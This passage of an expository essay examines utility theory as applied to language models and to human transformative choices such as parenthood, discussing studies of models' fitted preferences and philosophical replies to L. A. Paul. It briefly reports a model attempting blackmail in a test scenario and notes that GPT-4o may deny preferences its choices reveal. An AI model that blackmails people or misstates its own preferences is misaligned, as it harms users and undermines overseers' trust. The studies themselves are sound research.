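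In tests on models with one billion to thirty billion parameters, the method performed as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. This is evidence that the curve is useful for training, but not that the chatbot has learned people's attitudes to risk. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in the probability of an answer, which raters don't experience as money won or lost. The researchers also replaced Tversky and Kahneman's original curve with one that is easier to compute, and left out probability weighting. When a rater marks the wrong dose as bad, her rating doesn't show how unlikely that error would have to be before she would accept a more confident chatbot.

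### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to all these methods. They think preferences are the wrong place to start, because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose two raters both prefer a short answer to a long one. The first is reading on her phone, and the second noticed a false claim in the long answer. They make the same comparison, but they will disagree about a long answer with no mistakes. A reward model that learns only from the comparison can't predict that disagreement.

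Judging whether something is "helpful", "honest" or "novel" also requires more than detecting a feature of the text. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what others have already found.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. When the nurse considers the job abroad, she first evaluates both options by each of her values separately, such as her career, her father's care and her friendships. She then commensurates, or weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can. She may know how much extra pay would make up for a longer journey to work but not how to weigh her career against being near her father, in which case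 her ranking has a gap. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has. The weighing can depend on the situation, and a single utility function would show only its result.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the model as part of a research agenda, and it has its own identification problem. If we can't separate one reward function from one planner by watching the nurse, it will be even harder to separate her several evaluations from the way she weighs them and the way she decides. They acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal her values, and suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful", because the models have learned how people use these words.

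A defender of preference learning can reply that a reward model can take reasons into account. It could score honesty and helpfulness separately and combine the scores with different weights for different tasks. It could also be trained on raters' explanations as well as their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think a single reward suits limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also grant that a compact score is useful in practice because nobody could list every comparison a person might make.

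This is a good defence of how developers mostly use reward models now. A rater who compares two answers is usually judging how well each one follows the instructions, not ranking the futures it might lead to, and a score can summarise that judgement fairly well. If the nurse asks a chatbot whether to take the job abroad, the reward model can favour a clear and considerate reply, but the raters' comparisons contain no information about which of the two lives she would prefer.

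## What tests of language models show about fitted utilities

Researchers can also fit utilities to a language model's choices. Because a model can answer thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, researchers can check the fit far more thoroughly than with a patient or a nurse. They can then test whether a utility function that fits its answers also predicts any of the model's other behavior.

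### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. A model that always replies "A" therefore picks each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent between them.

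Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers concentrated on the pairs whose answers would be most informative. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a spread σ, as if its value varied a little from one answer to the next. The chance of picking x over y is

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1 apart. If σ² is 0.5 for both outcomes, the model picks x 84 percent of the time, and if σ² is 2 for both, 69 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula would have to treat the second pair as closer in value, whereas this one can treat the answers about those outcomes as more erratic.

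Larger models gave more consistent answers. If a model answered at random, about a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a preference cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples did. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices better in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the question gave no odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The fitting formula doesn't guarantee a close match, because the utilities of sure outcomes come from how consistently a model picks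 one over another, and the medicine example showed that such scores can differ from vNM utilities.

A small average gap doesn't show that a model satisfies independence, though. The person who followed Buchak's formula in Allais's gambles violated independence, yet her values for the four gambles differed from their expected utilities by an average of only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The evidence for completeness is weaker still. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive answers as a sign that completeness is emerging. But completeness doesn't require decisiveness, since indifference between two outcomes also satisfies it. And a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap.

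### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most striking results concern what the models ranked highly. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

for each country, where N is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

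This figure depends on a, which measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of lives. Suppose a is the same for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. If a is 0.5, one Japanese life is worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten American lives. If a is 1, it is worth only about three. A model whose choices respond only weakly to the number of lives will therefore appear to have an extreme exchange rate even if its bias between countries is mild.

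Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems and offer some evidence that these guide behaviour. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes, and the model gives up nothing by making it. GPT-4o and the other models in the study are also several generations old.

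### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurements on seven newer models and then tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On choices left out of the fitting, the fitted utilities were 94.4% accurate on average, which supports the earlier finding that models rank outcomes consistently.

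Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. The researchers compared 8,400 pairs of texts and tested other changes to the prompt the same way.

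| First text | Second text | Judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The highly ranked outcome also did not win reliably more than half the time in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to try hard won reliably more than half the time in 25 of them.

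This makes any large effect on these tasks unlikely, and the other comparisons rule out several simple explanations. The judges could detect better work, and the models could produce it. The outcomes also had some effect, since the models wrote worse texts when the outcomes were harmful, although Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Wider gaps in utility did not produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

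If effort is free, an expected-utility maximiser should do its best in both versions, since saving sixty pandas may rank low but is still better than saving none. Zhou and Ackerman found that the models did not do their best. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake, though the models improved when told to try hard.

The experiment does not rule out that the rankings influence behaviour. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. Another possibility is that preferences affect what a model recommends but not how well it works, just as a translator may prefer one charity to another but translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) that fits this second possibility. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed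 or no effects on their task performance. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they accept that preferences might influence behaviour in settings they did not try.

Testing any fitted utility function on held-back answers shows only whether someone answers the same kind of question consistently. The function may not help predict what they will do when the question changes.

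### Models as stand-ins for people

Some social scientists use language models as substitutes for human participants. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they tried to change a model's utilities by training it to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated from US census profiles. Such substitutes are useful only if they choose as people do.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models with questions based on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers then fitted detailed curves to the choices one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, made between a sure amount and a gamble.

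The model switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became higher. Its utility for money was close to a straight line, it weighted outcomes by nearly their stated probabilities, and it showed little loss aversion. A model like this would choose an 80 percent chance of 4,000 over a certain 3,000, because the gamble pays 3,200 on average, but four in five of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the certain amount.

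In other respects it was far from a maximiser of average payoffs. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This alone doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because the model might treat the unknown odds as worse than even. We would need a pair of questions like Ellsberg's to rule that out. When Tak and colleagues asked for prices, the model gave a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name prices that seem fair to the other side.

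The fitted curves also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. They got a milder and more human-like effect by altering the model's internal activity directly. A researcher could therefore make participants cautious with a prompt, but would have little control over how cautious they were.

The detailed results come from one small model and may not hold for others. For instance, Qwen3-4B accepted less compensation for longer delays, which makes little sense, but a version twice the size did not. The broader finding, that reasoning brings models closer to expected value, appeared in several model families. It suggests that better reasoning may make models worse substitutes for people in experiments where people depart from expected utility.

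### One-word answers about money

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments and answer with a single letter, so the models had no chance to reason first. Each investment was described by its average return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers studying people have to infer such scores from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read them directly for the seven models whose internal workings are public.

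They assumed that an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a client asks for a choice between a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 10 percent return with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier investment has the higher value only if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. The version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, at 0.0031, would choose it, and Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would choose the safer one. A client who left the decision to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she used.

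These models look more cautious than Qwen3-4B did when it could reason. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't attribute the difference to reasoning alone. Still, it is unwise to describe a model's attitude to risk without saying how it had to answer.

The choices were mostly transitive. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 95.7 percent of triples, but its table gives 85.7 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The models always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk. But most of them assigned very different probabilities to two investments that differed only in their labels. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by swapping the labels and averaging.

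Adding a third investment worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On the researchers' index, where 1 means the odds stay the same, Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. The models usually ranked the original two in the same order, so the change affected the strength of the preference, which a cardinal utility is supposed to measure, more than its direction.

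Buchanan and Foster also trained one model, Llama 3.1, towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched the targets. Developers can therefore train a model to follow a chosen utility function in a narrow set of decisions, but someone must first work out which β the client should have.

### Selfish or short-sighted

A poor choice may reflect a bad plan rather than an unusual preference. Suppose two players each receive ten tokens a round. Every token a player contributes to a shared fund returns 0.4 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner. If she contributes all ten, she gets four back and loses six. But if her partner copies her in the next round, his contribution brings her eight, so even a selfish player should contribute if another round follows. If she keeps her tokens, we might call her selfish when she has failed to look ahead.

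Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. Three models played games of this kind against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. One game involved a shared fund, another the risk of a collective loss, and the third a resource that players could exhaust. The researchers assumed that a model values a result, up to a choice of unit, by

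m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is its own earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weight a measures altruism, and m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how often the model looked only one step ahead, how heavily it discounted later rounds, how reliably it picked the better action, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random.

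Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how she plans. That result still applies to Abels and colleagues, who make progress by allowing only a few kinds of mistake and assuming at the outset that the models usually plan ahead and choose well. If a model made some other systematic mistake, their method could still treat that mistake as a preference.

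The models also took fifteen tests of concern for others and for the environment, ten established and five designed for the study. All three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in these tests, but their estimated altruism in the games was close to zero, and their concern for the environment was lower too. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models earned more for themselves than their test results predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

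Utilities fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour was not arbitrary. The tests may have been misleading because they resemble questions about what a considerate person would choose. Games with several conflicting goals make it less obvious which answer looks considerate, though the study doesn't establish that this is the reason.

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. The estimated weights broadly matched the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.985 out of 1 in the game about collective loss but only 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. Someone who wants a model to negotiate for her would need to check its behaviour in the kind of negotiation she has in mind.

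### Asking which conversation was happier

The studies so far measured decision utility. Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to measure language models' experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience feels to them. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes and criticises their method in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026).

Ren and colleagues gave each model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them. Some conversations involved creative work, others dull clerical tasks or users in distress. The researchers then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" and fitted a mean and a spread to each conversation, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. Across 56 models that also judged images and sounds, the answers were fairly coherent, and more so in larger models.

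Ren and colleagues checked the results in two ways. They asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after each conversation, and the ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the fitted utilities. They also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity after the models had read a conversation but before they were asked about it. These predictions matched 82.9 percent of the models' choices, almost as many as the 84.6 percent for utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The researchers take no position on whether models are conscious. They claim only to have found "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning states that play the same role in behaviour as pleasure and pain do.

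Williams accepts that something inside the models varies systematically with the conversation, and does so before anyone asks. But several states other than pleasure would produce the same results. A model might represent one conversation as preferable or more valuable without being in a pleasant state. It might also be judging how an assistant in that conversation would feel, much as an actor keeps track of his character's pain without being in pain himself.

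Research at Anthropic makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model used the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. Researchers who find the pattern for joy therefore can't tell from that alone whether it represents the model's own apparent joy, a user's or a character's.

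Williams proposes looking at motivation instead. Pleasure normally leads an animal to continue or repeat what it is doing, displeasure leads it to stop or avoid it, and more intense feelings have stronger effects. Existing studies provide little evidence of this in models. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern, the model became less likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, so whether the pattern was pleasant or unpleasant did not explain the change.

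Zhou and Ackerman suggest that their null result counts against feelings in models, because in humans the preferences that motivate effort usually come with feelings. Their evidence is indirect, since they offered models outcomes in the world rather than more or less pleasant conversations. Researchers could test Ren's measure more directly by letting a model continue or end conversations and checking whether it stayed longer in those with high fitted utility. Staying longer could still reflect a preference without any feeling. Researchers could also present the same transcripts as a stranger's conversations and ask the model which one made the stranger happier. If the ranking stayed the same, the fitted utilities would give no reason to think the model had been reporting a state of its own.

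## Whether a person can rank an experience she has never had

Ren and colleagues asked language models about conversations that were already over. People often have to rank experiences before having them, including some unlike anything they have lived through.

### Tasting before buying

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson pointed out that shoppers can judge the style of a dress before they buy it, but have to eat a brand of tinned tuna to find out whether it is any good. Economists call goods like the tuna *experience goods*. Not all of them are experiential goods, which people value for the experience of using them. A battery, for example, is an experience good only because people have to use it to find out how long it lasts.

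Suppose a shopper has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. She thinks she is equally likely to love it or hate it. Eating a whole one has a utility of 10 if she loves it and −10 if she hates it, and trying a small sample first lowers her utility by 1.

| | She loves it | She hates it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
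| Buy it without tasting | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Taste it, and buy it only if she loves it | 9 | −1 | 4 |

She should taste the durian first, for the same reason that Russell's machine should ask before booking a flight. If she thinks she has a chance p of loving it, tasting is worth 10p − 1 and buying it without tasting is worth 20p − 10. Tasting is therefore best when p is between 10 and 90 percent. Outside that range, she is so sure of her reaction that the sample isn't worth its price.

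The shopper doesn't have to imagine the taste, because she can treat whether she will like it as an unknown fact about the world, like tomorrow's weather, and give it a probability. She can also find out by buying a small sample cheaply. But no one can try emigrating or having a child on a small scale first, and a parent who dislikes having a child can't reverse the decision.

### Why parenthood may be different

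In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like. Her argument has four premises.

1. For someone making the decision in this way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for her.
2. She can't know what it is like until she has a child.
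3. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't work out its value, even approximately.
4. To choose rationally, she has to compare the approximate expected values of her options.

If all four are true, she can't rationally choose on this basis either to have a child or to remain childless.

The first premise describes how people in Western societies are supposed to decide whether to have children. Guides for prospective parents tell them to ask whether they would be happy as a mother or father and how they see themselves in ten years. Someone may have other reasons, such as wanting to pass on her genes. Paul answers that the experience of being a parent could be so good or so bad that it "swamps" those reasons.

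Paul supports the second premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position, because no other human experience resembles having a child of one's own.

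Under the third premise, Mary also can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, because she doesn't know what it looks like. Even if someone told her it would be frightening, she wouldn't know how intense the fear would be.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it greatly changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her deepest preferences. Having a child is usually both. The four premises concern only her lack of knowledge. A change in her preferences is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if she knew exactly what parenthood would be like.

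Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that the argument would apply to far more than parenthood. If Mary leaves her room and someone asks her on a date, accepting gives her a small chance of one day becoming a parent. To calculate the expected utility of the date, she would need a utility for parenthood. Almost every decision carries some chance of a new experience, so if the argument works, it rules out almost every use of decision theory, which is a good reason to suspect one of its premises. Paul later narrowed her claim to high-stakes decisions where other people's reports conflict and a person's core preferences may change.

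### Knowing that it will be good without knowing what it is like

Dougherty and colleagues reject the third premise. They distinguish what an experience is like from how much a person values it. Mary and her prison guard may both know the taste of sugar, yet Mary prefers it to salt and the guard doesn't. A person can also know how much she would value an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured, but they can tell that they would hate it.

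In another of their examples, a funfair has a closet where visitors have a very rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary doesn't know what happens in the closet, but going in would be sensible.

She can watch other people as well as listen to them. We can see that a dog chasing a ball is enjoying itself, though we will never know what it is like to be a dog. She can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has always disliked anchovies and soy sauce will probably dislike Vegemite, a very salty Australian spread. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence that he would like being a parent.

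Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's *Transformative Experience*, similarly concludes that if an experience is valuable to someone because of how she responds to it, she needs to know only that she will like it. Sharadin (2015) also thinks reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational decision.

These examples show that the third premise is false as a general claim, but they are easy cases. Everyone who enters the closet likes it, and entering requires no sacrifice, so Mary only needs to know that the experience is good. A prospective parent has to give up sleep, money and time with friends, so she also needs to know roughly how good parenthood would be for her, and parents disagree about how good it is.

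### Putting the uncertainty into the lottery

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes to treat her decision like the shopper's. She may not know her utility for being a parent, but she can give a probability to each value it might have. The expected utility of having a child is then

u₁ × P(her utility is u₁) + u₂ × P(her utility is u₂) + … .

In his example, 70 percent of a large random sample assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 percent a low one. Without other evidence, she can reasonably think there is a 70 percent chance that she would assign it a high utility. If a high utility is 10, a low one is −10 and staying childless is 0, having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

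Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* explains why she doesn't need a list of everything parenthood could be like. Suppose you can enter a room where you will either gain or lose £5. You can list both possibilities, and you know what each is like. But if you try to list everything Vegemite might taste like, you may leave out a taste you have never come across. Every possible taste still has some utility for you, and utilities are numbers, so you can list the possible utilities instead.

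The method depends on accurate probabilities. Parents may feel they have to say they are glad they had children. If half of those who are not glad say they are, and 70 percent of all parents surveyed say they are glad, only 40 percent actually are. The expected utility in our example then falls from 4 to −2. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* replies that standard probability theory can correct for unreliable reports, but this works only if the person deciding whether to have a child has some idea how many parents misreport.

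If a person has no evidence about how much she would like an experience, one common rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely. The post considers someone whose utility for Vegemite might be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. With equal probabilities, the average is −18, so he should refuse it. But if he had left out −100 as too extreme, the average would be 2.5 and he should eat it. The post accepts that equal probabilities can depend on how we divide up the possibilities, but notes that this is an old problem for probability in general. That is a fair reply to the charge that new experiences are a special case, though it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to have a child.

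She also can't get the sizes of the utilities directly from a survey. As we saw, each person's vNM scale has its own zero and unit, so a parent's 10 may not equal hers. She could instead ask parents to compare parenthood with things she has also experienced. A mother might say that having her son was as good as a 60 percent chance of a happy marriage and a 40 percent chance of living alone. If the childless woman knows both of those lives, she can place the answer on her own scale. She must then assume that her ranking would resemble the mother's, which is more plausible if they already agree about many other things. Pettigrew says he would abandon the 70 percent estimate if he learned that the people in the sample had very different utilities from his in every other part of life.

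### Whether she is still deciding for herself

Paul also objects to relying on surveys for another reason. She describes Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the evidence shows she would be better off without. Paul finds this bizarre. She thinks people want to make such choices *authentically*, by consulting their own point of view, and that Sally has let other people's experiences replace hers.

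Pettigrew answers that Sally uses other people's reports to find out what her own utilities would be, so she isn't deferring to the majority. Someone who obeys the customs of her social group against her own wishes does defer, because she replaces her own utilities with the group's. Dougherty and colleagues add that Sally's decision can be first-personal either because she imagines the outcome from the inside or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. They think authenticity requires only that aim, which she can pursue with any evidence she likes.

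Whether this answers Paul depends on why Sally wants a child. If she wants one because she expects to be happier, then, as Bykvist argues, she should change her mind when she learns that she probably won't be. But she may want a child for its own sake and be willing to be less happy. In that case the survey hasn't measured what she cares about, and an adviser who told her to stay childless because of the survey would be replacing her goal with another.

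### When the other reasons are enough

A person may not need to know the value of an experience if her other reasons are strong enough. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, show this with a prospective parent who gives 40 percent of the weight in her decision to her partner's wishes, 35 percent to money and 25 percent to what parenthood will be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and money doesn't favour either option.

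| | Have a child | Stay childless |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Money | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Total without the experience | 0.575 | 0.175 |
| Total if the experience would be as bad as possible | 0.575 | 0.425 |

Having a child is the better choice even if the experience turns out as badly as it could, so she can choose it without knowing what the experience is like. If the experience had at least half the weight in her decision, it could always override the other reasons.

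Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to rate, from 0 to 10, the importance of six considerations when deciding whether to have a child. Imagining what parenthood would feel like received 17 percent of the total, less than discussing it with a partner (20 percent) or the financial costs (19 percent). They then assumed that each of the other five considerations pointed entirely towards having a child or entirely away from it, and went through all the combinations. On average, those five settled the choice in about 65 percent of the combinations.

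The 17 percent is weak evidence that people care little about the experience. With six considerations to rate, hardly anyone could have given it half the weight, because someone who rated it 10 would have had to give the other five no more than 10 points between them. The calculation also limits how good or bad the experience can be, since each consideration gets a score between 0 and 1. Paul's claim about swamping is that the experience may be far better or worse than those limits allow.

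Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, tries to rule out harmful swamping, where a bad experience outweighs a person's other reasons for a choice. Suppose a woman wants to have a child. Her earlier life-changing choices turned out well when she made them because she wanted the outcome, and other parents report the same about having children. She can then expect the experience to count in favour of having a child. If her other reasons make that option at least as good as her alternatives, she can rationally choose it. This is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't help someone with no strong desire either way, or a young person making her first choice of this kind.

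### Twenty-four hours as a parent

Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, suggest another reason people gave the experience so little weight. People tend to rely on what they can easily judge. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds will choose one by its size and ignore its clarity, even if he would care about clarity once an expert taught him to see it. Likewise, people may give little weight to what parenthood is like because they know they can't judge it.

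If this is right, people should want to find out what parenthood is like. Chituc and colleagues asked for the same six ratings from 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40, who ranked the considerations in the same order as before. The participants then imagined a way to sample parenthood briefly, which is normally impossible. They could travel to a possible future, spend 24 hours as the parent of their own child, and return with vivid memories and no time lost.

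Of the 100 participants, 76 said they would go, and 91 percent of those would pay to do so. The median price was $150, but the mean was $137,450 because a few people named sums of up to $10 million. Among people who were certain they didn't want children, 47 percent would go, compared with 96 percent of those who were unsure but leaned towards having them. Most of those who would go said they wanted to see what being a parent was like.

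The results fit the shopper's calculation, in which a sample is worth buying only if she is unsure how she will react. They also make it hard to argue that people don't care what parenthood is like. Curiosity about time travel may explain some of the answers, but Chituc and colleagues doubt that it explains the pattern, because novelty alone wouldn't appeal most to people who were undecided about having children. They propose checking this by asking the same question of parents who are considering a second child, since they already know what parenthood is like.

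The sums of money are weaker evidence, because nobody had to pay. A single day would also be a poor sample of parenthood, because a visitor could learn what it is like to hold her baby but not how ten years of broken plans or growing attachment would change her.

The study therefore supports Paul's first premise for many people but does not bear on the third. Participants who wanted the trip to help them decide better treated parenthood much as the shopper treats durian. They thought they might or might not like it, and that finding out could change their decision.

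### Consistent preferences without reasons

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to Sally's preferences as long as they satisfy its axioms, whether she formed them through careful study or by watching a romantic film.

Pettigrew calls this the *preference-first* conception of decision theory, in which utilities only represent preferences a person already has. He contrasts it with a *deliberative* conception, in which she uses her utilities and beliefs to decide what to prefer, or to justify her choice afterwards. He agrees that Paul's challenge affects only the deliberative conception.

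This protects the theorem but gives up much of what people want from it. If Sally is undecided, she can't consult a utility function that exists only once she has made up her mind. If she has no ranking even after thinking it over, her preferences violate completeness. If she has a ranking but knows nothing about parenthood, a doctor or a machine that served her preferences would be acting on a guess. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) credits Paul with a similar concern, that uninformed preferences may be no better than uninformed utilities.

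### Avoiding the unknown, or seeking it

Suppose someone offers our shopper a gift worth 1 unit of utility if she eats a whole durian without tasting it first. Eating the durian is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, so the offer has an expected utility of 1, including the gift, and she should accept. The philosopher John Collins thinks a rational person may refuse because the experience is unknown, even if she would accept a familiar gamble with the same average.

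To allow for this, we can treat her utility for eating durian as *indeterminate*. It has no single value or average, and any number from −10 to 10 is a permissible estimate. With the gift, eating the fruit is worth anything from −9 to 11. It is better than refusing on some estimates and worse on others, just as the nurse with a preferential gap had no single utility for staying. The shopper may then refuse by following a further rule, such as choosing the option with the better worst case. People who avoided Ellsberg's unknown odds could be following a similar rule.

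This seems right for some choices. A person with no idea how she would react to a powerful drug isn't obliged to assume that good and bad reactions are equally likely. But caution of this kind can also prevent her from learning. If she pays for a sample of durian, at worst she loses 1 unit, while if she leaves the shop she loses nothing, so a shopper who always compared worst cases would never pay to try anything new. Collins can reply that avoiding the unknown is only sometimes reasonable, but then we need a way to tell when it is.

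Paul's own proposed solution in her book, as Bykvist explains it, is that a person should ask whether she wants to *discover* what it is like to be a parent, whether or not she will enjoy it. She can judge the value of the discovery now because that value doesn't depend on how the experience turns out.

Bykvist objects that many people, himself included, don't care about such discoveries and aren't irrational for it. Even for a curious person, the solution leaves out most of what is at stake, since she will learn a good deal about parenthood in the first year but will still be a parent for decades afterwards.

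Some people value an experience partly because it is dangerous. Randell argues that lotteries can't measure the value of such an experience. A mountaineer would have to compare a gamble with reaching the summit of Everest for certain, but a climb that can't fail is not the climb she values. We could redescribe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a climb that might have killed her", but Randell replies that if success is guaranteed, the climb involves no real risk of failure.

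This is a good objection to the measurement, and it resembles the problem with counting regret as part of an outcome. But the mountaineer can still compare the whole expedition, risks included, with staying at home, so the objection doesn't show that she lacks preferences. It also applies only partly to parenthood. Randell thinks that the risks of a life-changing choice often add to its value, but grants that a danger to one's child only makes the experience worse.

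### Whose preferences count

Bykvist thinks the real problem with such choices is that they change what a person values. Suppose a woman currently prefers evenings with friends to evenings with a family. She knows that if she adopts a child, she will come to prefer family life, and that if she doesn't, her preferences will stay the same. Even if she can predict her feelings perfectly, she may still not know whether to decide by her current preferences or by those she would have after adopting.

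Pettigrew suggests that a person evaluate an option by taking a weighted sum of the *local* utilities she has had, has now and would have later if she chose it. Her local utility at a given time measures how much she values a way of life at that time. Here we leave out past utilities and use made-up numbers.

| | Her utility now | Her later utility as a parent | Her later utility if childless |
|---|---|---|---|
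| Life with a child | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Life without a child | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, adopting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. Both selves value staying childless at 6, so she should adopt. If she gives her present self three quarters of the weight, adopting is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25, so she should stay childless.

Pettigrew doesn't claim to know what the weights should be. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing in old age doesn't feel bound to vote for what she will want then, so it may seem natural to give less weight to a later self whose values are very different. But by the same reasoning, the woman in our example would dismiss her later self as a parent merely because that self will love family life, which seems narrow-minded. She can't settle the matter by asking which preferences she would prefer to have, because that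 answer changes too. She now wants to value friends more than family, and as a parent she will want the reverse.

Another problem is that the selves' utilities aren't on a common scale. Randell notes that Pettigrew measures them with lotteries in his later book on the subject, but lotteries don't provide a common scale here any more than they did for the nurse and her colleague. If we shrank the parent's utilities by a third, her 9 would become 6, adopting would be worth 5 with equal weights, and the woman should stay childless. Memory might help a person compare how strongly she feels now with how strongly she felt before, but she could only make that comparison after the decision.

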